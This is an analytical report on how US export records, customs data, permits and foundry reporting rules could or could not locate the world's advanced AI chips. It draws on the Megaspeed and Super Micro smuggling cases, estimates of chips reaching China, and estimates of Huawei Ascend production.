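The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, shows how little outsiders can conclude from knowing that a check took place. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarizes a timeline of the case that the Commerce and Justice Departments published in November 2026. Commerce began investigating in 2024 on suspicion of export violations. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed a senior executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

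Megaspeed denies diverting chips, and the two departments announced no charges against it in their statement. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List, its list of restricted companies, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Suppliers now need a license to sell them US-controlled goods, and BIS is likely to refuse it.

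Neither the departments nor Megaspeed is known to have published the rating from the June 2025 check or the number of chips the agents identified. In November 2026, Megaspeed announced that a US law firm would inventory its chips, but it did not disclose how many it owned or what BIS had examined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. An October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office repeats a press report that US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. A halt census would count those chips as located, although nobody could have been training a model on them.

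Megaspeed's stock of chips also kept growing after the visit. Thairath Online, a Thai news site that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, cites Malaysian and Indonesian customs data showing that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, it imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors in November 2025 alone. Even if the agents had counted every chip Megaspeed owned in June, their count would have been well out of date by the end of the year.

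Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal block list in June 2025. But Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*, citing the New York Times, reports that more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026. Nvidia has not explained why the shipments continued. So a supplier's decision to block a customer does not prove that the customer has stopped receiving the supplier's chips, especially when other companies build and sell the servers.

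Nvidia itself visited 12 facilities in three Southeast Asian countries and said in November 2025 that everything was where it should be. But two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's hardware, according to Hindustan Times. Nvidia declined to comment. The operators may have been mistaken, or the hardware may have been in another company's name, but the dispute is hard to settle without a list of serial numbers and addresses.

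Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reports that one of Megaspeed's largest landlords has since replaced it as a tenant and given another company all 68.4 megawatts earmarked for Megaspeed. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, that is enough power for about 55,000 H100s. The report doesn't establish how many chips Megaspeed had installed there or where they went. Malaysia's trade ministry is investigating whether Megaspeed's subsidiary sent any chips out of the country, and the prime minister has said there is no evidence that it did.

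A visit could also find that Chinese companies are using chips remotely, which would not by itself show that the chips had been diverted. Megaspeed, for example, rented chips to Alibaba. Before November 2026, US rules generally allowed such rentals if the chips stayed outside China.

### The Super Micro indictment

Federal prosecutors in New York brought the Super Micro smuggling case in March 2026 against three defendants, including a founder of the company. The servers allegedly passed through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia on their way to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which helped lead the investigation, calls it the largest chip smuggling case ever. The allegations have not yet been proven in court.

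BIS puts the value at $2.5 billion, while Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the defendants diverted $510 million worth of servers. The larger figure may cover everything the intermediaries bought and the smaller one only the servers that investigators traced to China, but neither account explains the difference. The two sums would correspond to roughly 74,000 and 15,000 chips at about $34,000 per chip, the average value of Megaspeed's imports.

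If the allegations are true, US records listed thousands of chips as being in Southeast Asia when they were in China. Deceiving inspectors, as alleged, would have made those records look more reliable than they were. Random sampling does not protect against such deception if inspectors can't recognize the real machine.

### How many chips have gone astray

The indictments give a minimum for the amount of smuggling, if prosecutors can prove them. The joint statement on Megaspeed counts 17 defendants in six other investigations, charged over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. Prosecutors in Taiwan have charged nine people over 74 servers, and prosecutors in Singapore have charged an executive over the purchase of 917. The Singapore charges concern suspected criminal dealings by the seller and don't establish where the servers went. A total of such cases would leave out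 undetected smuggling, and it could count some servers twice if several companies handled them.

Journalists and researchers have tried to estimate undetected diversion from evidence at the chips' destination. The Financial Times examined dozens of sales contracts and company filings, interviewed people with knowledge of the deals, and concluded that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*. Nvidia said it had no evidence of diversion. Sellers offered servers with eight Nvidia B200 chips for about $489,000 each. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 2,000 servers containing 16,000 chips, or some 37,000 H100-equivalents. This is only a rough conversion because the actual mix included older chips.

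C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. In one, universities and research institutes buy the chips directly. This kind of tracing can identify buyers and intermediaries that inspectors should visit, but it doesn't count all the restricted chips that reach China.

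The widest estimate, from the research institute Epoch AI, is that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips reached China through 2025. Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) reports the range without explaining the method. It also describes the figures as numbers of chips, but Epoch often works in H100-equivalents, and if these figures are too, the number of physical chips would be different. The range is therefore useful mainly as an indication of scale.

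| Source of the figure | Method | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro indictment, as described by BIS | Criminal investigation; allegations | Not given | $2.5 billion of servers |
| Super Micro indictment, as described by Korea JoongAng Daily | Criminal investigation; allegations | Not given | $510 million of servers |
| Financial Times, reported by PC Gamer | Contracts, company filings and interviews | Three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion of chips |
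| Epoch AI, reported by Blaze Media | Not given | Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million chips |

The estimates are broadly compatible. Spread evenly over the 13 quarters from October 2022 to the end of 2025, Epoch's range is 22,000 to 123,000 chips per quarter. The Financial Times figure of about 16,000 chips for one quarter is a little below that range if Epoch was counting physical chips and inside it if Epoch was counting H100-equivalents. Because the newspaper's figure is a minimum, it is consistent with Epoch's range either way. But smuggling was probably not steady, and the comparison can't show which end of Epoch's range is closer to the truth.

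Megaspeed's 136,000 imported chips do not belong in the table, because importing chips into Malaysia or Indonesia is not diversion. The investigators are trying to find out whether any of them later went to China.

An end-use check can correct the records for the country where a diverted chip was supposed to be. If inspectors find 1,000 chips missing from a data center in Malaysia, an analyst can subtract them from Malaysia's total but can't add them to China's without evidence that they went there. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it would require buyers outside the United States to use software that identifies the location of their servers, so that tracking chips wouldn't depend on occasional visits.

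## Chips sold without a license in the United States, in allied countries and before the controls

Nvidia's location software will apply only to buyers outside the United States, and export law stops at much the same boundary. The EAR regulate exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. A cloud company in Virginia that buys 20,000 accelerators from a server builder in Texas does none of these things, and neither does one that imports them from Taiwan. The seller needs no license, however powerful the chips are. (It may not supply an American buyer that it knows will export them illegally, but obeying that ban creates no file at BIS.)

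The November 2026 rule did not change this. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* notes that the new control on data centers with Chinese customers applies only to data centers abroad. A Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia without anyone applying to BIS for a license, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point.

### The American share

According to the most recent estimate, published in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* on 27 October 2026, 72 percent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China (including chips that China makes itself), and about 18 percent elsewhere. Even if BIS had a perfect record of every chip abroad, it would have located at most 28 percent of the world's AI computing power.

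Epoch worked this out from customs records and figures on domestic production. The method depends on companies packaging nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, a bottleneck that 何 (2026) describes in the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Almost every such chip in an American data center has therefore passed through customs, usually even if its silicon was made in Arizona. Customs records can show which country received the chips, but national totals don't include addresses.

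The American share of new computing power has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch's yearly figures, reports a share of 60 to 63 percent from 2022 through 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. It also reports that China has 18 percent of the chips but less than 10 percent of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models. Inspectors counting chips would therefore have more work to do in China than its share of computing power suggests.

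For an older estimate, Epoch AI used a different method, adding up the clusters that researchers knew about in May 2025. It found about three-quarters of their computing power in the United States and 15 percent in China. Known clusters are a biased sample because some countries publicize theirs more than others. The Federal Reserve (2026), whose staff used Epoch's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. The two methods have different weaknesses but give nearly the same American share, which is a good reason to believe it.

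Smuggling is unlikely to change the estimated US share much. Epoch estimates that up to 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled, with a median of 660,000. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If 1.6 million of those were in China and the customs method had wrongly counted them all as American, the US share would be about nine percentage points too high. The actual error should be far smaller, because much of the known smuggling went through Southeast Asia.

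*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds the usual caveat that a chip's location does not show who uses it.

### Chips that their makers keep

Some of the AI chips in the United States were never sold to another company. Google and Amazon design their own chips, called TPUs and Trainium, and install them mostly in their own data centers. Stanford HAI attributes over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia and says Google and Amazon supply much of the rest.

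According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent from the previous quarter, while their total computing power doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

Outsiders can estimate TPU output from Broadcom's accounts, but the accounts don't show where Google put the chips. Trainium output is even harder to estimate, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes its Trainium figures as its least reliable. Amazon's large Trainium data centers set a firm minimum for the number of chips, but above that Epoch relies on indirect evidence and a few analysts.

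Google and Amazon presumably know which building each of their in-house chips is in, since they have to power and repair them. In-house chips could be among the easiest in the world to locate if their owners shared their inventories. If the owners refused, the chips could be among the hardest to find, because no reseller or customer has separate records of them.

A chip can need an export license even if nobody sells it. If Google sends TPUs to its own data center in Singapore, the shipment needs a license or a monthly report, just as a sale would. TPUs have also begun to reach outside customers such as Anthropic, so an inspector can no longer assume that every TPU is in a Google building.

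### Customs entries, tariffs and company accounts

A customs entry for a server names the importer and the consignee and gives a tariff code, a quantity and a value. Since nearly all AI hardware in the United States is imported, the entries should cover most of the chips in the country. But the consignee's address may be a warehouse or an integrator's plant. If 500 servers arrive in Dallas and a truck takes them to a data center 200 miles away, customs has no reason to record the trip by truck.

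The tariff codes are also too broad to pick out AI chips reliably. UA.News' *US goods imports hit record $365.3 billion in October*, which summarizes a Fortune article, puts US imports of AI products at $116 billion in September 2026. That one month's total would buy about 3.4 million accelerators at $34,000 each, the average value of Megaspeed's imported chips. Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips in total through October 2025, according to a disclosure that Epoch AI uses to test its own estimates. The import category evidently includes much besides accelerators.

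A tariff exemption may help narrow down where these chips are. In January 2026 President Trump exempted certain advanced chips from a 25 percent tariff if they were intended for US data centers. An importer who claims the exemption states what the chips are for, which an ordinary customs entry doesn't show. But the claim describes only an intention, and an importer could save about $8,500 on a $34,000 chip by making a false one. The exemption also covers only the models subject to the tariff. Unless customs also collects the data center's address and proof of installation, the claim adds only a country and a purpose to what a sale record shows.

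Company accounts are more useful for estimating total chip sales than for locating the chips. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom report revenue when they deliver to their immediate customers, which can be server assemblers, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. The chips may then take weeks or months to reach a data center and start running.

Local tax filings are more promising in some places. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, taxes the computer equipment in them, so the owners declare it to the county. The returns give the cost of the equipment rather than the number of accelerators, and many other jurisdictions exempt data centers from such taxes. Where the returns exist, they are official records tied to a place, and owners file them every year.

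### Power connections and permits

A large data center is hard to build without leaving local records. The utility has to connect it, the local government issues building permits, and state regulators usually have to approve the backup generators. These records give the site's address, often before any chips arrive.

They don't give a chip count. Epoch estimates that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its accelerators, because servers, networking and cooling need power too. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, so a 100-megawatt site has room for about 71,000:

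100,000,000 W ÷ (2 × 700 W) ≈ 71,000 chips

A B200 is rated at about 1,000 watts, so the same site could run only 50,000 of them, but they would match the computing power of about 114,000 H100s. An inspector who knew the size of the power connection but not the model of chip could therefore misjudge the site's computing power by 60 percent, even if the building were full. Many data centers aren't full when they open, and some hold ordinary servers.

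Researchers have used evidence of this kind to find many of the largest sites. But the data centers whose locations Epoch publishes account for a minority of the world's estimated AI computing power. The rest is in smaller buildings or in large ones that outsiders have not identified.

| Record in the United States | Gives the site's address | Gives a chip count |
|---|---|---|
| Customs entry | Sometimes | Sometimes; units may be servers or parts |
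| Tariff exemption claim | Only if customs asks for it | As on the customs entry |
| Supplier's accounts | No | By estimate, for all sites together |
| Local equipment tax return | Usually | No; gives cost |
| Power connection or permit | Yes | No; sets an upper limit |
| Owner's own inventory | Yes | Yes, but the owner files it with nobody |

### The attempt to make owners report

The federal government tried once to make owners report where their AI chips were, and this was the closest it has come to a register of the chips inside the United States. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power.

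BIS proposed a permanent version on 11 September 2024. Each quarter, companies would have notified BIS if they had a covered cluster or planned to acquire one within six months, and BIS would then have sent them questions. A covered cluster was a set of machines that were linked at more than 300 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second.

The threshold was about 101,000 chips at the H100's 16-bit speed and about 50,500 at its 8-bit speed. Very few sites were that large. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1 in Memphis as the largest AI data center that month, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, as the previous largest, with 80,000. BIS expected its thresholds for clusters and for training runs to cover no more than 15 companies.

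The threshold would have covered more sites each year, since Epoch finds that the record for the largest data center has doubled every seven months. But it applied to each cluster, not to a company's total. A company with 40,000 H100s at each of five sites, without fast links between them, would have had 200,000 chips but no cluster above the threshold. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a halt census would need a much lower threshold, or a requirement that a company list every site once its total passed some limit.

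President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and BIS apparently never finalized its proposal. No general federal rule now requires an American company to report where its AI chips are.

BIS can also use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to supply information about the industries that national defense depends on. BIS uses this power to run mandatory surveys of industrial supply chains. In January 2024, for example, it began surveying American companies about where they get their older types of chips. It could in principle survey data center owners about which chip models they have, how many, and at what addresses.

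Such a survey would need few respondents. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A similar share, 71 or 72 percent, is located in the United States, but the two shares cover different chips because the five companies have data centers abroad and other American companies own chips at home. If the five companies included their foreign sites in their answers, BIS would also learn about some of the license-free chips in allied countries.

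OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, so the survey would have to go to their cloud providers. Developers and outside investors own shares in some data centers, so two co-owners could both report the same chips, or each could leave the reporting to the other. BIS could avoid both problems by asking whoever operates the site.

The legal basis is less secure. Critics of the 2023 order argued that Congress meant the Act for defense production, not routine supervision of AI companies. Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it. And a survey covers only one point in time, so BIS would have to repeat it to learn about later movements.

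### Allied countries

Some of the 18 percent of computing power outside the United States and China is in countries that aren't allies, including the Gulf states and the five countries that came under the license requirement in November 2026. The share that buyers in Japan, South Korea, Australia and most of Europe acquired without a license is therefore smaller than 18 percent, but Epoch's summary doesn't give that figure.

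If servers are flown directly from Taiwan to a buyer in Osaka and the sale needs no US license, the shipment leaves no routine US record. The official evidence of it is in Taiwan's export records and Japan's import records.

Comparing two countries' customs records is a useful check, but the records often disagree. Isabel Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the difference, because a smuggler has to deceive the Malaysian authorities but may have no reason to hide the servers from Chinese authorities. Accurate records can also differ, because one country may list where the goods were made and the other where they were last shipped from. An analyst who found a gap between Taiwan's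 and Japan's figures would have to rule this out before concluding that any chips were missing.

Allied governments also have records of data centers. European Union rules require operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report each site's location, installed power and energy use. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, that is about 400 H100s, a far lower threshold than BIS proposed in 2024. The reports don't separate accelerators from ordinary servers, but they would give inspectors a good list of places to visit.

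The main difficulty in these countries is that nobody has yet asked owners to declare their chips, although most of the governments could order them to. US export records can't supply that information in the meantime.

### Sales that came before the controls

Other chips were sold without a license to places where the same sale would now need one. The best-known examples are Nvidia's A800 and H800. The October 2022 controls applied to chips that combined high computing power with very fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 and sold the slower versions to China as the A800 and H800. Those sales needed no license until BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect that November. Sales of Nvidia's H20 to China needed no license until 2025.

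The chips' names are a misleading guide to their computing power. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, while the H20 has about 2,370. 100,000 H20s therefore have about as much computing power as 15,000 H100s. This is one reason China's share of the world's computing power differs from its share of the world's chips.

No license file shows where the license-free chips went, but a chip's model is a strong clue to which country it is in. Epoch infers that Chinese companies bought the vast majority of the H800s, H20s and AMD's similar MI308Xs, and considers most chips owned by Chinese companies likely to be in China. To find the building, an investigator would need records from the sellers and server builders. Exporters must keep their records for five years, so in late 2027 they may start discarding those for the earliest A800 sales.

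A newer group of chips sold without a license is in Southeast Asia. Using Epoch's data, ChinaTalk counted about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese. The general license requirement did not cover sales to Malaysia and Indonesia until 19 November. Some of the chips may have needed a license anyway because the buyer had a Chinese parent company, but others arrived lawfully without one.

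Researchers could nonetheless identify many of the buildings. Three sites in Johor hold roughly 94 percent of the overseas computing power that Epoch tracks at locations linked to Chinese tenants. There is thus better evidence of where some chips in this group are than there is for many licensed chips, although the quantities are estimates of each site's capacity, not counts of chips.

### How fast an old group shrinks

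Once a license requirement starts, nobody can lawfully add to the license-free group, while the world's stock keeps growing. Let the group have computing power *P* on that day and the whole stock *S*. If the stock grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years

share = *P* ÷ (*S* × *g*^*t*) = (starting share) × *g*^(−*t*)

The starting share can't exceed 1, so the group's share after *t* years is at most *g*^(−*t*).

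The best current value for *g* is about 2.6, Epoch's figure for growth in the computing power of all chips sold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the same analysis, gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Growth was faster before that, at about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. It may slow further, so the table includes a factor of 2.

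| Years since the license requirement | Largest possible share, *g* = 2 | *g* = 2.6 | *g* = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 38 percent | 30 percent |
| 2 | 25 percent | 15 percent | 9 percent |
| 3 | 13 percent | 6 percent | 3 percent |
| 4 | 6 percent | 2 percent | 1 percent |

The A800 and H800 controls were three years old in November 2026, so all the AI chips sold anywhere before them should make up no more than 6 percent of today's computing power, and probably nearer 3 percent because growth was faster in the early years. The A800s and H800s are only part of that. To take an invented figure, if they had made up 10 percent of the world's computing power in November 2023, they would now make up about 0.6 percent. The Southeast Asian group's share has had little time to shrink in this way.

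Retirement changes these figures very little. Epoch's totals include every chip sold, working or not, and Epoch expects retirements to have only a small effect because AI hardware lasts several years and most of the stock is new. Old chips normally wear out first, which would make the group's share fall faster than the formula predicts. A country that can't buy replacements might keep its old chips running, but even if every other chip from before November 2023 had been scrapped, the world total would be at most 6 percent smaller and the surviving group's share would hardly rise.

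A small share can still be a lot of computing power. One percent of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents in Stanford HAI's estimate is 171,000, more than the largest data center in the world had in September 2024. The old chips can still do everything they could when new, and perhaps more with better software. Because newer chips are more powerful, the old chips' share of the number of chips falls more slowly than their share of computing power, and an inspector would have nearly as many of them to find as before.

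The formula also assumes that factories keep making AI chips. If a halt stopped production of new AI chips as well as frontier training, *g* would drop to about 1, and every license-free group would keep roughly the share it had when the halt began.

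## Chips made outside the reach of US export records

An H800 in Beijing has no license file, but Nvidia and the server builder have records of selling it. If a Chinese company designs a chip, orders it from a Chinese foundry and sells it to a data center in Inner Mongolia, neither BIS nor any American company has a record of the sale. Most such chips are Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI computing power that China produces.

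### Who makes the parts of an Ascend

SMIC, China's leading foundry, is now Huawei's main supplier of dies. US export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so SMIC's processes are roughly two generations behind those TSMC uses for Nvidia, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. SMIC also throws away more of what it makes. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, joins two large dies in one package. Its successor, the Ascend 950, uses two smaller dies, probably because a small die is less likely to contain a defect.

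High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside the dies, has been harder to get than the dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that China had acquired 13 million foreign HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung, whose Chinese customers passed them on to Huawei. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month after the US announced controls on HBM in December 2024, before sellers had to comply. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so the total is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

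Some HBM also reached China after that date. Two distributors allegedly supplied it attached to chips that didn't work, so that buyers could reuse the memory. China's producers, CXMT and the smaller XMC, have only begun to make HBM in quantity. Huawei therefore built one version of the 950, the 950PR, around slower memory that CXMT can already supply.

### How many Ascends there are

Patel and colleagues estimate Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI estimates it at 800,000. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch takes some of its data on Chinese memory production from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Patel and colleagues' estimate. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*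 (2025). That would mean about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, less than half Patel and colleagues' figure. Patel and colleagues also reject a reported figure of 200,000 Ascends, arguing that SMIC can make over a million dies with a small part of its capacity.

Estimates for 2026 differ even more. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, while Epoch's median estimate for all Ascend chips is 1.5 million. Epoch's breakdown explains most of the gap. The H100-equivalents in each row below are calculated from Epoch's total and the Ascend 950's performance.

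| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of the memory | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Remaining stock of foreign HBM | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

The two forecasts are close on how many chips Chinese HBM can support but differ on the other 1.26 million. Patel and colleagues assumed that the foreign stock would run out and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, whereas Epoch expects Huawei to ship 750,000 chips with slower memory. Epoch's forecast matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. The forecast's least reliable figure is for smuggled memory, which Epoch estimated from unusual jumps in the two distributors' revenue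 and calls highly speculative.

Some published figures also measure different things. Bloomberg reported a plan for up to 1.6 million *dies* in 2026, which would make at most 800,000 two-die chips. MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance* (2025), which retells the Bloomberg report, adds that the total includes dies already in stock. SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. A wafer started in June 2026 would therefore become a chip around February 2027, so wafer counts and shipment counts would put it in different years.

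Epoch's total implies that a 910C is worth about 0.79 H100s and a 950 about 0.51. The 910C has a TPP of about 12,500 and the 950 about 8,000, both well over the 4,800 at which US law puts a chip in the top tier. If the older 910B, which has one die, is half as fast as the 910C, Huawei's 805,000 chips from 2025 come to about 575,000 H100-equivalents. These figures reflect rated performance, and users probably get less out of the chips because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

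The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a lower estimate of Huawei's output. It argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei making less than half as much as Nvidia, which implies that Huawei's output before the increase is below 0.5 percent of what Nvidia will make that year. Epoch puts Huawei at just under 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, or 6 percent at most, but thinks the share could be around 1 percent through 2028 if Huawei had only Chinese HBM. Much of the dispute is therefore about how long Huawei's supply of foreign parts will last.

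Other Chinese companies, including Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, are increasing production of their own AI chips. Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, but it has to compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and for memory. If Huawei makes 80 percent of China's AI computing power, the other designers together add only about 220,000 H100-equivalents in 2026.

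### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Many of the dies in these chips came from Taiwan. In 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found TSMC's dies inside the 910C. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after a diverted die was identified, according to Particle News' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*.

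If none were lost in packaging, 2.9 million dies would be enough for 1.45 million 910Cs, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

The US claimed jurisdiction over these dies because Huawei was on the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule extends to chips that TSMC makes with American tools. Patel and colleagues call the supply a violation of export controls. But the dies never left an American port, so there was no EEI filing. Because Huawei bought through a front company, nobody applied for a license in its name either. TSMC presumably had an accurate count of the dies, but its sales records would have named the front company as the customer.

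Import and export values would have been little help either. The 2.9 million dies cost $500 million, or about $170 each, which is around half a percent of the price of a finished Nvidia accelerator. An official searching trade data for expensive AI hardware would have had no reason to notice them.

Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still getting networking chips and server processors from TSMC through other shell companies. These parts are not AI accelerators, but ordering them from TSMC would free capacity at SMIC to make more of Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

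### A legal claim without a count

In May 2025 BIS claimed authority over many chips made inside China. It warned in guidance that a foreign direct product rule is likely to apply to certain advanced Chinese chips, because their designers or foundries probably used US technology or software. Mondaq (2025) quotes BIS as seeing "a high probability that a BIS license was required" to design and produce them. EAR General Prohibition 10 forbids dealing in goods involved in a violation, so BIS concluded that even using such a chip without its permission could lead to penalties, including imprisonment.

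The guidance gives BIS a legal argument against a data center in, for example, Malaysia that installs Ascends, but it doesn't show whether any data center has done so. It doesn't require anyone to report how many chips they made, bought or installed, and it may discourage owners outside China from admitting that they have any. BIS also has no practical way to demand sales records from Huawei or SMIC in China.

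The US government may have its own intelligence on the subject. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the government secretly maintains a credible estimate. Any such estimate would come from sources other than export filings.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can do more about chips that Chinese companies order from foundries abroad. Its foundry rule of January 2025 was meant to make it harder to use front companies. BIS explained that designers could misstate a chip's performance and that contracts could prevent a foundry from examining the design to check. A customer could also order modest dies and have a separate packaging firm combine several into a chip above the control threshold.

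A foundry must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled chip unless it comes from a trusted designer or has a low transistor count. Foundries and packagers can verify transistor counts and manufacturing processes, so BIS preferred these to performance claims.

Trusted designers can be either approved or authorized. *Approved* designers have been vetted by US agencies and appear on a public list, which first had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet and Amazon. *Authorized* designers have not yet been vetted. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of a set of mostly allied countries, have no parent company in Macau or a D:5 country, and agree to give the foundry information about themselves. Under the January 2025 text, a designer could gain this status after 13 April 2026 only if it had applied to become approved, and the status would end 180 days after the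 application. BIS also published a list of 24 approved packaging companies whose transistor counts a foundry could rely on.

Foundries must report to BIS every quarter on the controlled chips they make for authorized designers. Each report includes the designer's name, address and contact person, the product names, the model numbers if known, and the quantity sold. The foundry also attaches a questionnaire about warning signs, such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a customer who pays too much. Reports are due a month after the quarter ends.

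### What changed in November 2026

Under the original rule, a Chinese designer could still get an advanced processor made abroad if the foundry or an approved packager attested that its transistor count was low. The November 2026 rule removed that option for designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, several groups of countries of concern or the five countries now subject to license requirements. According to the National Law Review, such a designer generally has to be approved or authorized. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country are not eligible for either status.

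BIS also added a license requirement for any foundry or packager that ships a controlled advanced chip, to any country, for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized. The January 2025 rule's worldwide reach had depended on the license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, and became doubtful when BIS stopped enforcing that rule. The new requirement is a separate provision in the regulations.

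Together these changes would make it harder to repeat the Sophgo purchase openly, because a foundry would have to ask who owns the designer and apply for a license if the owner was a Chinese company. But a front company in Taiwan or Japan whose real owner is well hidden could still pass as an authorized designer, and the quarterly reports would then list its orders under a false description.

### What the factory reports count

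Reports from foundries are a poor starting point for a census. BIS designed them to monitor unfamiliar customers, so they leave out nearly all the world's AI chips.

| Who designed the chip | Example | What BIS receives under the foundry rules |
|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | Nvidia, Alphabet | No routine count |
| Authorized designer | A new company in Taiwan | Quarterly report with quantities |
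| Neither, using a foundry abroad | A Singapore startup that BIS has not vetted | License application |
| Chinese designer using SMIC | Huawei | Nothing in practice |

The quarterly reports leave out Nvidia and Alphabet because BIS trusts them, and Huawei because a Chinese company can't become an authorized designer. Even if SMIC obeyed every US rule, it would file no quarterly report on the Ascend, because it would have to apply for a license instead. A new designer holds authorized status for 180 days, so it would appear in only two or three reports before it either lost that status or received BIS approval, which would end the reporting.

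Where a report exists, it identifies the chip's designer but not its user. Suppose a designer in Taiwan orders 40,000 dies for a chip that needs two of them, and a tenth of the packages fail. The designer gets 18,000 working chips and sells 10,000 in Japan and 8,000 in Germany. BIS would have a report of 40,000 dies at the designer's office in Taiwan. An official who knew the number of dies per package and the failure rate could estimate how many chips exist, but would still have to ask the designer where it sent them.

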